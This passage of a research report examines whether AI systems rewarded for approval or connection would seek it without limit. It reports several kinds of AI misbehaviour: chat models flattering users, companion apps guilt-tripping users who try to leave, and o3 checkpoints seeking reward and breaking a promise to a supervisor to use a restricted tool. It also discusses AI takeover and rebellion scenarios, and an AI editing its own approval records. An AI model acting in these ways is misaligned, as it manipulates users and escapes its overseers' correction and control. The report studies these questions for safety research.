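In this experiment, low energy gave a drive of about 3.0 and high energy about 0.05. An agent low on energy therefore reduced its drive by about 2.9 when it ate, and feeding a partner low on energy reduced the agent's drive by about 1.5. The agent had a reason to help, but a stronger reason to eat first when both were hungry. An agent that could not see its partner's energy passed food often and indiscriminately, while one that could see it was better at helping when the partner was low on energy.

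In another version, the agent had to infer its partner's energy from an outward expression. It learned to read its own expressions, then read its partner's in the same way. In a task that required carrying food along a corridor, coupled pairs that could see and interpret expressions survived for about 2,800 steps on average. Pairs without the coupling survived for about 340, even when the agent with the food could read its partner's state.

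The result clearly shows that knowing about a need is different from having a reason to meet it. But these agents regulated energy, not company. A partner's drive can never be negative, so a partner could only add to the agent's own drive or leave it unchanged. By this measure, the agent would be at least as well off without a partner, which is the opposite of loneliness.

### What simulations cannot show about brains

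Khan's agents sought company below 0.8 because he gave them that set point, so their behaviour is no evidence that mice or people have one. Keramati and Gutkin were cautious on this point in both papers. They limited their theory to rewards with a known regulatory system and called its extension to social rewards a key challenge. The isolation and reunion neurons in mice are now candidates for part of such a system.

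Even a good fit to behaviour would not show that the brain stores a preferred level. Suppose that loneliness pushes a man to see more of his friends while tiredness and work push him to see less, and the two balance at four evenings a week. He will return to four evenings after any disturbance, although nothing in his brain represents the number four. Keramati and Gutkin argue that such a balance can be rewritten mathematically as a drive with its set point at the balance. They see this as a strength of their theory, because it covers both cases. But because the same equation fits both, researchers would need recordings from the brain to tell them apart.

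Researchers have begun to make such comparisons for salt. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* relates the theory to how dopamine responses to salt depend on an animal's need for it. An equivalent study of social contact would first need a unit for measuring it.

Behaviour could still help distinguish a set point from a minimum. Keramati and Gutkin simulated a lever that delivered one gram of food per press for an hour and an eighth of a gram per press after that. An agent that kept its level above a minimum switched immediately to a faster, steady rate of pressing. An agent that aimed for a set point waited its usual interval, got too little food, pressed in a rapid burst to make up the difference, and then settled into a steady rate.

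Researchers could test whether social contact has a set point by letting a mouse press a lever for eight-minute visits from a cagemate, then cutting the visits to one minute. A burst of pressing after the cut would be evidence for a set point, and the experiment would not require crowding the animals. But animals may also press faster for a while because a familiar reward has shrunk, so the researchers would need to check whether the burst ends when the mouse has made up the missing minutes.

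## Would an AI rewarded for approval or connection keep seeking more?

Developers train chat models partly on human ratings, and the reward has no set point. This helps explain why chat models flatter people too much. It does not show that a model will keep seeking approval after a conversation ends, and there is little evidence so far that any model does.

### The argument

The worry about such a system rests on three premises:

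1. The system's reward rises with the approval it gets.
2. Nothing in the reward falls as approval accumulates.
3. Through training, the system comes to pursue approval.
4. Therefore, no amount of approval is enough for it.

The same argument applies to connection if we replace approval with closeness or time spent together.

Anyone who can see the reward rule can check how it scores approval. Establishing what a trained system pursues is harder, because training adjusts billions of numbers and nobody sets the system's goals directly. The conclusion that "no amount is enough" is also ambiguous. It could mean that the system flatters too much in each answer or that it keeps looking for new occasions to be praised, and a system could do the first without the second.

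### Training on human ratings

A chat model starts as a program that has learned to continue text by predicting a vast amount of human writing. Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described what became the standard way of turning such a program into an assistant. People rank several answers to the same request, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their rankings. It gives each answer a score, r, such that:

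probability that people prefer A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the reward model predicts that 73 per cent of people will prefer A. It would predict the same if the scores were 102 and 101, because only the difference matters, so no score means "approved enough".

The chat model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty limits how far the chat model drifts from the original, so training tries to raise:

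average score − β × drift

Drift measures how much more likely the trained model is to give its own answers than the original model was, averaged on a logarithmic scale. The constant β sets the strength of the penalty. In the best model training can reach, each answer's probability is its original probability multiplied by e^(r/β), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the original model responds to a user's poem with honest criticism 90 per cent of the time and flattery 10 per cent of the time, and flattery scores 1 point higher. If the penalty's weight, β, is 0.5, ideal training raises the share of flattery to 45 per cent. If β is 0.1, the share rises above 99.9 per cent. The penalty limits how far training goes, but the limit depends on the distance from the original model, not on how much approval the model has already received.

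No variable in this procedure records past approval. The reward model takes a request and an answer and returns a number, so the score does not fall as approval accumulates. The changes that training makes to the model can shrink, however, because many training methods compare each score with an expected score and change the model in proportion to the difference. If a model's answers reliably score 8, another 8 changes almost nothing. The model's tendency to flatter stays as strong as before, and an answer that scored 9 would still strengthen it, so the shrinking changes only resemble satiation.

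The missing variable also means that a chat model doesn't respond to isolation as an animal does. In the Harvard experiments, a mouse's need for company grew over five days alone. A chat model that receives no messages for five days computes nothing, and answers the next message as it would have on the first day. Some products keep notes about past conversations, and a note that a user has been away for three days could change what the model writes. But the reward doesn't include a growing shortage of contact unless a developer adds one. By the tests this report applied to animals, ordinary training on ratings fails on both satiation and deprivation, because the system it produces doesn't seek less approval after getting plenty or more after going without.

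### Predicted approval and real approval

Reward rises with the approval that the reward model predicts, rather than with approval itself, and the prediction can be wrong. Companies also reward their models for things other than approval, such as writing a program that passes its tests.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect of wrong predictions in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let a large reward model stand in for human judges and trained smaller reward models to predict its scores. They then selected answers that a small model scored highly. As the selection became stricter, the small model's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. When they drew many answers and kept the best one, the large model's score followed this curve:

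true score = d × (a − b × d)

Here d is the square root of the drift, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. With invented values of 1 for a and 0.1 for b, the true score peaks at 2.5 when d is 5 and returns to its starting level when d is 10.

That work used models that are now small and old, but later research found the problem in newer methods. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) found a similar rise and fall in training methods that learn from rankings without a separate reward model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved that the drift penalty can fail completely if a reward model occasionally makes enormous errors. A chat model can then earn a very high score while being no more useful than the original. The reward models they tested did not seem to make such errors.

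A model pushed hard towards high scores may end up with less approval than one pushed gently, an effect called over-optimisation. The high score is then a false sign of approval, just as the sweetness of saccharin is a false sign of calories.

Something like this happened in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The company began to withdraw it within days because it flattered users and endorsed poor ideas. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believed this had weakened the main reward, which had been keeping flattery in check. Trials with a small share of users had looked good, although some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off.

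A reward for single answers may be especially prone to this failure, because people tire of praise. A user might give a thumbs-up to the first compliment and find the fortieth irritating. A score that covers one answer at a time doesn't account for the previous thirty-nine, so the missing record here is of the user's appetite for praise rather than the model's.

Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to please people at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. People who discussed a real conflict with a sycophantic model became surer that they were right and less willing to make peace. Yet they rated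 its answers as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again.

Cheng and colleagues' result explains how ratings can sustain sycophancy even if the model doesn't seek approval. Users reward flattery, developers train on what users reward, and the next model flatters more. Developers can also train models to flatter less. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that sycophantic replies had fallen from 14.5 per cent to less than 6 per cent on prompts designed to provoke them. We would expect this drop if flattery is a habit that training can weaken, but a model that pursued approval would also flatter less once its graders began to mark flattery down.

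### Does reward become the goal?

The weakest premise is that the system comes to pursue approval. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward shapes a system's behaviour without becoming its goal. For example, when a person eats pizza with friends, the taste triggers a reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as "the pizza shop is nearby". Few of those thoughts are about reward, so the person comes to care about pizza and friends. Similarly, if someone presses a button to reinforce a robot whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, training strengthens whatever the robot was computing about rubbish. The robot may later work out what the button does, but its training has given it no reason to seize the button.

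Training selects for systems that get a lot of reward, but it need not produce systems that seek reward. Turner points out that evolution selected for reproductive success and did not produce people who care only about that. Selecting for reward selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies it. For example, if a robot earns reward only when it reaches the one red object in a room, training favours robots that head for red objects as much as robots that seek reward.

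On this view, a chat model may open with praise because such openings scored well, without representing approval internally. We could test this by having a user say that compliments annoy them. A model that pursued approval should stop complimenting them, whereas one with a fixed habit might continue.

The objection is weaker against approval than against reward in general. A chat model never sees its reward number in a conversation, but it often sees signs of approval, such as thanks and compliments. If the robot can come to aim at getting rubbish into bins, a chat model can come to aim at pleasing users. Turner's argument allows for this, because a user's being pleased is distinct from the reward that accompanies it.

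He also limited the argument to training methods that reinforce actions directly, without planning from a learned model of the world, and he had not analysed what happens when training starts from a language model, as it does for current AI assistants. Such a model has already been trained on text about rewards and graders, so it can produce thoughts about reward early on, which further training can then strengthen. He added that training on a wide range of tasks might favour thinking about reward, since reward is what the tasks have in common. Companies now train language models on very wide ranges of tasks.

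### Evidence on reward-seeking

It is hard to test whether a model pursues reward, because a model that tries to please its grader and one that tries to do its job behave identically as long as the grader rewards the job. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what a model believed about its grader. They made two copies of a model and trained each on invented documents, such as news articles and textbooks. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred a certain style of code and another authority, such as users or OpenAI's leadership, preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed the preferences. The researchers then computed:

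grader gap = rate of the style when the grader favours it − rate when the grader opposes it

The gap would be 100 points for a model that always followed the grader and −100 for one that always followed the other authority.

Højmark and colleagues applied the test to checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed to improve its abilities and included no safety training. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, tended to grow as training went on. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two other authorities against each other. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular, rather than to authority in general.

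They also tested honesty by requiring the model to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Before reading any documents, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at about the 87 per cent rate in the table. The main change was that it became honest when it believed honesty would earn reward.

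This is good evidence against the strongest reading of Turner's essay, which is that training never makes a model care what its grader rewards. One transcript matches his definition of a reward optimiser, a system that chooses reward over completing its task. A user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of data indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers, and the model answered 4. Højmark and colleagues chose that transcript as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens. But in tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two o3 checkpoints took actions aimed at the grader in 39 to 42 per cent of transcripts and explicitly reasoned about graders in 30 to 32 per cent.

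*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, describes how the researchers checked their method on three models they had trained to please the user, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model favoured. It also measured a large increase, from 33 to 86 points, in a model that other researchers had trained to cheat on tests.

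These results are weak evidence that a chat model would crave approval. The o3 checkpoints had no safety training, and the graders in the honesty test rewarded finishing tasks or being honest rather than being liked. Højmark and colleagues also expect reward-seeking to depend on context. In ordinary chat, a model might use simple rules about satisfying users, and it might reason about graders only in tasks that resemble its training.

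*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) uses the word metagaming for a model's reasoning about how people test and oversee it. Evidence from real use suggests that explicit metagaming is rare in chat. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.03 per cent of a sample of ChatGPT's turns, according to a discussion of *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*. The true rate of reward-seeking could be higher, because a model can act on beliefs about its grader without stating them.

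The experiments also cannot show whether a model values a grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to itself. The difference matters because a model that seeks approval as a means can get enough of it. A model that wanted only to avoid retraining, for example, would need to please its graders only until the threat had passed.

### Approval Reward in people and in AI

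A model might also seek approval because people do. Steve Byrnes, who studies the safety of possible future brain-like AI, proposes a mechanism for this desire in people, which he calls Approval Reward, in *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). Byrnes suggests that when two people pay attention to each other, one person's good feelings produce a reward in the other's brain, and bad feelings produce the opposite. Imagining what a friend would think has a similar effect. He believes that this happens thousands of times a day and underlies credit-seeking, status-seeking and pride in following rules. The brain circuit he proposes is hypothetical.

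Byrnes contrasts this with how engineers usually reward machines. Suppose a developer secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices a robot following the rules. Byrnes expects the robot to learn to want to be noticed following the rules, and to break them when it would benefit from doing so. A person can feel proud of an honest act that nobody saw because, in his account, the brain's reward also responds to thoughts.

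Byrnes thinks chat models behave to some extent as though they had Approval Reward because they learn from human writing. He takes no position on whether this will last as language models become more powerful. He expects systems trained mainly by reinforcement learning to have no Approval Reward unless programmers add it. If he is right about imitation, a chat model could seek compliments even if developers never rewarded it for approval, and we could infer little from the shape of its reward about when it would stop. It might also imitate the way people stop, since human writing includes people ending conversations and going to bed.

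*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (Byrnes, 2026) considers deliberately building a reward for approval into a brain-like AI, along with Sympathy Reward, which makes other people's pleasure rewarding. Byrnes fears that an AI with sympathy alone might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. A concern for approval could counteract this by giving the AI a reason to respect what people want.

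Byrnes also describes how an AI far more capable than people might act on a desire for approval. If it wanted admiration, it might brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so that they could feel more adoration than any human now can. This extreme case of the non-saturation argument requires more than a reward without a set point. The AI must also have admiration as a goal, plan far ahead and have the power to alter people's minds.

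Byrnes gives that warning to the pessimist in an imagined dialogue. The optimist replies that people also care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character, and nobody tries to brainwash a cartoon character. Someone who wants to be the kind of person a hero would admire can succeed by acting well and doesn't need to accumulate approval. Byrnes thinks an AI could have such motives and keep them despite a great imbalance of power, but only if its designers set it up in the right way, and he does not claim to know how. Nobody has built this kind of AI, so the dialogue identifies possibilities without providing evidence about which is likelier.

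He treats loneliness as a separate drive with its own brain circuit, citing the Harvard mouse study. This fits the human evidence, which suggests that company satisfies people better than approval does. An AI that had Approval Reward but no counterpart to loneliness would have copied the human social drive that shows less evidence of a limit.

### Too much in one answer, or more over time

Almost all the evidence that training on approval goes too far concerns individual answers. GPT-4o and the models that Cheng and colleagues tested flattered users too much when responding to them, but those findings don't show that the models tried to arrange further conversations.

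Whether a longer conversation brings a model more reward depends on how developers combine the scores. Suppose every answer scores 8. If training adds the scores in a conversation, five answers total 40 and ten total 80, so the model gains by keeping the user talking. If training averages the scores, or treats each answer separately as in the standard method, the extra five answers bring no advantage. Even a model that perfectly pursued reward for single answers would make each one as pleasing as possible but have no reason to want another. According to the discussion of the toy environment, people who first saw o3's reasoning often took it for "just a reward-on-the-episode seeker". Such a system could seek reward without limit during a task and still be indifferent to everything after it.

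A company that rewards its model for long conversations, or for users who come back the next day, removes that limit. Companies that make companion apps have a commercial reason to do this. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 1,200 goodbyes on six popular apps. The companions responded to more than a third of them with emotional pressure, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. One of the six, a wellness app, never did this, so the behaviour is not inevitable.

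In experiments with simulated chats, such replies increased activity after people said goodbye, such as sending more messages, by up to 14 times. People stayed mainly out of curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain the effect. The user may well have had enough company for the day, but the app has no similar limit, and its reply can keep the conversation going after the user has stopped enjoying it.

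This is closer to open-ended pursuit than flattery is, because the pressure comes just when the contact is about to end. But the study recorded what the apps wrote, and several causes could produce the same words. A developer may have trained the model to prolong conversations or instructed it to act needy, or the model may be imitating clingy lovers in fiction. None of these causes requires the model to want anything after the user closes the app. The company can still profit from longer conversations, and may keep the version of the model that produces them.

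A better test would need an AI agent that works for days and can contact people when it chooses. Researchers could give some copies of the agent far more praise than others and count how often each copy asks for more feedback when the answer can no longer improve its work. An agent that only has a habit of flattery should have little reason to ask. If it pursues approval without limit, it should keep asking however much praise it has received, even when asking delays the task.

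## Would a set point make such an AI safer?

A set point would probably make an AI system less willing to gamble what it has on getting vastly more. It would not stop the system from taking steps to secure its supply, and a system deprived of approval would have a strong reason to take it. Few experiments have tested this on real models. In the closest ones, two small language models mostly held a single quantity at its target, but when they had two quantities to regulate, they often pushed one far past its target.

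### Less to gain from extreme action

Suppose an AI gets 9 units of approval a day for ordinary helpful work and could get a million by taking control of the people who approve of it, but would get nothing if the attempt failed. If its reward grows in proportion to approval, the attempt is worthwhile even with a 1 per cent chance of success, because the expected approval is 10,000 units. If approval beyond a set point of 10 units adds no reward, success is worth 10 and helpful work is worth 9, so the AI should try only when it is more than 90 per cent sure of success. The AI in Byrnes's dialogue that brainwashed people into adoring it had no such limit.

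Roland Pihlakas, who designs safety tests for AI systems, has argued since 2017 for giving AI homeostatic goals. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, he recommends giving an AI several such goals at once. He argues that in animals, too much of something harms the need it was meant to serve. A goal with a best range also lowers the stakes, because an AI can gain only so much by pursuing it.

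Giving an AI several goals should discourage it from sacrificing one for another. Suppose a companion app has two weekly targets for a user, 10 hours of conversation with the app and 10 hours with other people. The user has spent 4 hours on each, and the app can influence how they spend 6 free hours. If the penalty is the sum of the two shortfalls, the app does equally well by taking all 6 hours or splitting them. If the penalty is the sum of the squares of the two shortfalls, taking all 6 leaves a penalty of 36, while an even split leaves 9 + 9 = 18. But several goals are also harder to meet than one. A user with only 15 hours to spare can never meet both targets, so the app will always have a reason to press for more.

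### Set points, caps and risk aversion

The philosophers MacAskill and Thornley (2026), in *Risk-Averse AIs*, propose a different limit. They would train AIs to treat money, computing power and other resources as worth less and less the more they have. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. The ideal they recommend is:

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

Here w is the AI's wealth, u is how much the AI values it, and α sets how strongly the AI dislikes risk. The value keeps rising with wealth but never reaches 1.

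The table compares this with a cap and with a set point. It uses α = 0.1, and the set-point penalty is the squared distance from 10.

| Objective | Value of going from 10 units to 12 | Choice between 10 units for certain and an even chance of a million or nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 2 | The gamble |
| Cap at 10 | 0 | 10 for certain |
| Risk-averse | 0.07 | 10 for certain |
| Set point at 10 | −4 | 10 for certain |

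All three limits remove the AI's desire to take the gamble, but they differ in what the AI does once it has had plenty of conversation. An AI with a set point would end a chat because it had had enough. One with a cap would not care whether the chat continued, and a risk-averse one would continue as long as it gave up nothing by doing so.

Risk aversion of this kind also differs from satiation, because the AI never has enough, whereas a mouse is satisfied after an hour with its sisters. With this formula, the AI makes the same choices between gambles whether it already has $10 or $10 million. MacAskill and Thornley count this as an advantage, because the AI does not take more risks as it gets richer.

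### Paying an AI to cooperate

MacAskill and Thornley want risk aversion as a second line of defence, in case an AI has goals its developers did not intend. They imagine an AI with an α of 0.01 that thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of winning it the universe and will otherwise leave it with nothing. People offer to pay it for cooperating, but it thinks there is only a 51 per cent chance that they will keep their word.

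The AI gives the rebellion a 50 per cent chance of success and values the whole universe at no more than 1, so the rebellion is worth 0.5 to it. If it is 51 per cent sure of being paid, an offer of $394 is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−3.94)), or about 0.5001, so it cooperates. With the same odds, an AI that valued resources in proportion to their amount would want about 98 per cent of the universe. If the first AI were 90 per cent sure of being paid, $82 would be enough. No offer works if it thinks the rebellion is more likely to succeed than the payment is to arrive.

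Redwood Research, which studies how to use untrustworthy AI safely, would leave the AI's preferences alone and give it more of what it wants. Its *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* (2026) points out that some unintended preferences take almost no resources to satisfy. The main example is an AI that wants a high score from its grader. Developers could promise it the top score on every task unless they caught it undermining their control. If the AI did not mind which copy of the model changed, they could make the resulting change to a copy they never release.

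To find out how much reward is enough, developers would offer the AI a choice between a guaranteed reward and, say, a 99 per cent chance of whatever easily provided thing it most wants, then adjust the guaranteed reward until the AI was indifferent. An AI with no other unintended wants should then rebel only if its chance of success exceeded 0.99 times its confidence that the developers would keep their promise. If it were 90 per cent confident, its chance of success would have to exceed about 89 per cent.

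The essay's author tried a version of this on Claude Opus 4.6, offering real donations to charity. The model generally denied having such preferences, and in one of two trials it declined to choose. Two trials are weak evidence, and a model might also deny a preference because it expects people to disapprove. Redwood Research thinks the biggest obstacle to the plan is probably finding out what an AI wants.

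### Making certain of enough

The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the best-known objection to limited goals in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. An AI whose goal is to have only a fixed amount of something can never be completely certain that it has that amount, so it may keep gathering resources to check and protect what it has.

Suppose an AI wants 10 units of approval, values success at 1 and failure at 0, and is 99 per cent sure of success. Extra computers for checking its records would raise its confidence to 99.9 per cent, a gain of 0.009. Ten times as many might raise it to 99.99 per cent, a gain of 0.0009. The gains shrink but never reach zero, so an AI that loses nothing by acquiring computers has no reason to stop. If each step also took away 0.005 of value, the AI would take the first and refuse the second.

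A set point for approval does not solve this problem, because it penalises surplus approval but not surplus computers. This is a good reason to put the limit on resources themselves, as MacAskill and Thornley do, though their AI would still prefer more resources if it could get them safely.

Their main reply is that rebellion is itself uncertain. An AI that is 99 per cent sure of getting enough by cooperating would lower its chances by attempting a takeover that works 95 per cent of the time. In that case the wish for certainty discourages rebellion, but it does not discourage quiet, low-risk hoarding, and if it is too strong it can encourage petty theft. MacAskill and Thornley describe an AI that can either cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success. With a risk aversion (α) of 0.01, it cooperates. By the same formula, an AI a little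 more than seven times as risk-averse would steal.

An AI might also seize control to prevent a later disaster that would destroy everything it values. Thornley considers a case in which giving people honest advice leads to catastrophe 99 per cent of the time, while rebelling leads to one 50 per cent of the time. Rebelling looks far better on those odds alone, but the AI may be able to "bank" part of what it wants before disaster strikes. An AI that wants paperclips, for example, could spend its pay on making them. A risk-averse AI values that first modest amount almost as much as complete success. It should therefore give honest advice if it has at least a 49.5 per cent chance of banking something first, because its chance of ending with nothing is then below the 50 per cent it would face by rebelling.

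That reply suits goals an AI can achieve once and for all. A homeostatic need is harder to satisfy permanently, because the level runs down again. An AI that needs company every day, and has a 99.9 per cent chance of getting it on any one day, has only a 37 per cent chance of going a thousand days without a gap. It has little to worry about if it minds each missed day separately, since it misses only about one in a thousand, but if it cares about an unbroken supply, it has a great deal to gain by controlling the source of company.

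### Control of the supply

The AI has the strongest motive to control the source when it is deprived, because the squared penalty grows steeply with the shortage. Redwood Research illustrates the same point with hunger. Almost anyone would lie, cheat or steal if they had no other way to eat, so stable societies try to make sure people can get food honestly.

A hungry dog may obey its trainer better than a well-fed one, but only while the trainer can see it and holds all the food. AI developers would be like a trainer who can't see the dog, because much of the work they most want from advanced AI, such as research on making later systems safe, is hard to check. Redwood Research concludes that developers should satisfy the AI's wants before giving it such work.

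How well this works depends on what the AI needs. Developers can provide a grader's score at will, but company has to come from people. A companion app with a real set point for contact would let a user go once its need was met, unlike the apps that De Freitas and colleagues found pressing people to stay. But if all its users were drifting away, the app would have more reason than before to make them feel guilty about leaving. Its makers could avoid this by choosing a low set point or by letting the app meet its need from many users at once.

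Outsiders might also offer a deprived AI what its developers withhold. MacAskill and Thornley answer that a risk-averse AI cares more about whether an offer is credible than about its size. If it thinks the developers' $394 has a 51 per cent chance of arriving and a stranger's offer has at most a 50 per cent chance, it will refuse the stranger, even if the stranger offers the universe. This protects developers only if they have a better record of keeping promises than anyone else who can reach the AI.

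### Fooling the detector

A soft tunnel could quieten a mouse's isolation neurons without any company, and an AI may also be able to trigger its own detector without real approval. If a program records how much approval the AI has received, the AI could edit the record or collect praise from fake accounts. A set point makes this less alarming in one way, because an AI with a set point of 10 needs the record to read only 10, while an AI with no limit would always prefer a larger number. The AI with a set point might still resist anyone who tried to correct the record.

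A faulty detector can also raise or remove the limit. If the program registers only half of the approval the AI receives, the AI will stop at 20 instead of 10. If the reading sticks at 4, the AI will never stop, and from the outside it will look just like one with no set point.

Redwood Research's plan amounts to feeding the detector deliberately. MacAskill and Thornley considered something similar, paying AIs in points that have no use outside the scheme, and rejected it. An AI might care about the points but also want unlimited amounts of something else, such as paperclips. Having enough points would not then stop it from seizing a factory to make more paperclips.

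Redwood Research accepts that satisfying an AI's easily satisfied wants could make matters worse if it also has larger ambitions. If 90 per cent of an AI's motivation is to get a high score and 10 per cent is to gain power, then once it has the score, the desire for power would direct most of what it does. The AI could still lose its score if caught seeking power, which gives some protection. Developers need good evidence that an AI has no larger ambitions whether or not they adopt the plan.

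### Whether a satisfied AI would work

An AI that has enough may have little reason to do more. MacAskill and Thornley reply that an AI's effort need not fall as each extra dollar adds less utility. In their formula, the eleventh dollar adds more utility than the thousand-and-first, but this describes only which gambles the AI prefers, not how hard it will work for either dollar. Rich people work less for an extra dollar because they dislike effort, and training may be able to produce AIs that don't dislike it.

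The reply is sound as long as effort doesn't lower the AI's utility. With an α of 0.01, the eleventh dollar adds about 0.009 to its utility and the thousand-and-first adds about 0.0000005. If an hour's work lowered its utility by 0.001, the AI would work an hour for the eleventh dollar but not for the thousand-and-first. Effort might well lower the utility of an AI trained to finish tasks efficiently.

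The reply does not help an AI with a set point. Once the AI has reached that point, something other than approval has to keep it working. Redwood Research hopes this would be a genuine wish to help. On that view, an AI that no longer worried about its score might do better work, especially where a grader could not tell good work from work that only looks good.

People who commented on drafts of the Redwood essay disagreed sharply about whether a satisfied AI would be less useful. Some could not see why it would be, and others thought it almost certain. If the score was what had kept it trying, a satisfied AI might give up after its code had failed the tests ten times. Developers could train it to persist, but Redwood Research warns of "hedonic adaptation", in which the retrained AI no longer finds the old reward sufficient. The set point in the animal model also moves with experience, although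 the AI's would move upwards.

### AIs that no longer need the offer

Byrnes objects that offers of payment work only while people control what the AI wants. He imagines an AI running a hundred copies of itself around the world, supported by a hundred sources of income. A $500 offer from its developers would mean no more to it than money from any other source.

Under MacAskill and Thornley's formula, the AI values an extra $500 equally at any level of wealth. A defender of risk aversion can cite this, but it doesn't address Byrnes's point that the AI may still have no need to cooperate, because it can get the same amount elsewhere at no risk.

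He also sees a dilemma in relying on such an AI for advice about preventing a catastrophe. If people approve each plan before acting on it, the AI does best by proposing plans that sound good, which is sycophancy with much higher stakes. If they follow its plans without understanding them, they have no check on what it does. Promising to pay later for good advice does not help if nobody is left to withhold the money by the time people would learn the advice was bad.

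MacAskill and Thornley concede that their scheme fails for an AI that is almost certain it could rebel successfully. They hope to make deals with earlier systems that are less sure they would succeed, and to use those systems' work to make later ones safe. Redwood Research likewise describes satiation as a measure for the period before AIs become vastly more powerful than people. Byrnes has the stronger argument about the most powerful systems. The proposals remain useful only if there is a period when AIs are capable enough to help but not yet confident that a rebellion would succeed.

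One reader of the risk-aversion proposal worried that an AI that rebels only when sure of success would never make a visible, failed attempt that could warn people. Forethought, the research group that published the proposal, replied that an AI could provide the warning by revealing its true goals in return for payment. This would do less damage than a failed revolt, though it might persuade fewer people.

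### Language models asked to hold a target

All of this assumes that an AI given a limited goal will treat it as limited. In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models could do so over many steps. They ran Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini ten times each on several simple tasks, for 100 steps per run. At each step, the model read the current state and its latest reward as text, then replied with an amount to consume.

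In the homeostatic tasks, the model had to keep one or two quantities near a target while random changes pushed them up and down. It could raise a quantity by consuming more but could not lower it, so it had to wait after overshooting. The reward was lower when a quantity was above or below the target.

Both models mostly kept a single quantity near its target. With two quantities, both models sometimes pushed one far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini did well for about 40 steps, then kept adding to the second quantity and finished 227 above a target of 100. In another, it added more and more, taking 325 units on the 99th step, and finished 10,978 above the target. Throughout, it kept the other quantity near its target.

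Another task had no targets. At each step, the model divided 10 units between two stores. Each store brought smaller rewards as it grew, so the model should have kept the two roughly equal. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku put everything into one store from the 11th step on and ended with 1,076 units in one and 154 in the other. A hint that balance mattered improved the results but did not prevent every failure.

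Pihlakas and Kuriakose do not report how often each failure occurred. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, explain that averages would hide what happened, because failures began at different steps and favoured different quantities. That is a reason to publish individual runs, as they did, but they could have included a count as well. Without one, readers cannot tell whether a model ran away in two runs out of ten or in nine.

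Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximising when uncertain, and that they may also copy their own recent replies. The most dramatic run looks more like copying. For long stretches, GPT-4o mini's amounts rose by exactly 5 each time it consumed, from 15 to 20 to 25 and eventually to 325, as if it were continuing a series of numbers. The tasks did not require the models to see their earlier replies, so researchers could test this by removing that history. If the runaway behaviour then stopped, the failure would have little to do with maximising.

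The tests also differ from the proposals because the researchers told the models about a reward instead of training them on it. The results therefore concern how models follow an instruction over a long task, not how they pursue a goal instilled by training. Both models date from 2024 and are far weaker than those of October 2026. Pihlakas and Kuriakose used the same two models when they revised the paper in February 2026, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the tests on newer ones.

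Evidence on training is only beginning to appear. MacAskill and Thornley report that language models trained to be risk-averse over small sums were substantially, though imperfectly, risk-averse when the stakes were astronomical. This is encouraging, but experimenters can't test how a model would act if it had a real chance to take over the world. A more direct test of the homeostatic proposal would be to train a chat model on an approval reward with a set point, then check whether it seeks less approval after receiving plenty.

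### Copying the human need

A designer who copied the human need for company would also copy the unpleasantness of isolation. The reward needs some penalty for falling below the set point anyway, or the agent could gain reward by letting its social contact drop and then restoring it. Nobody knows whether an AI could ever feel such a penalty. MacAskill and Thornley think future AIs may have interests that matter morally, and they give this as one reason to pay them more than is needed to get their cooperation.

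The animal system also works badly after long deprivation, which can leave mice aggressive and lonely people wary of company. If a companion AI learned from its users as people learn from one another, it might learn to expect rejection after months of neglect and treat a returning user with suspicion. A fixed set point would not prevent this, because neglect would change what the AI expected, not how much contact it wanted.

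Engineers do not have to copy all of this. They could let the level of contact fall only while the AI is running, so that a month without users would leave it no more deprived than a minute. Such an AI could still get enough contact from a conversation and end it, but it would have nothing corresponding to loneliness between conversations.
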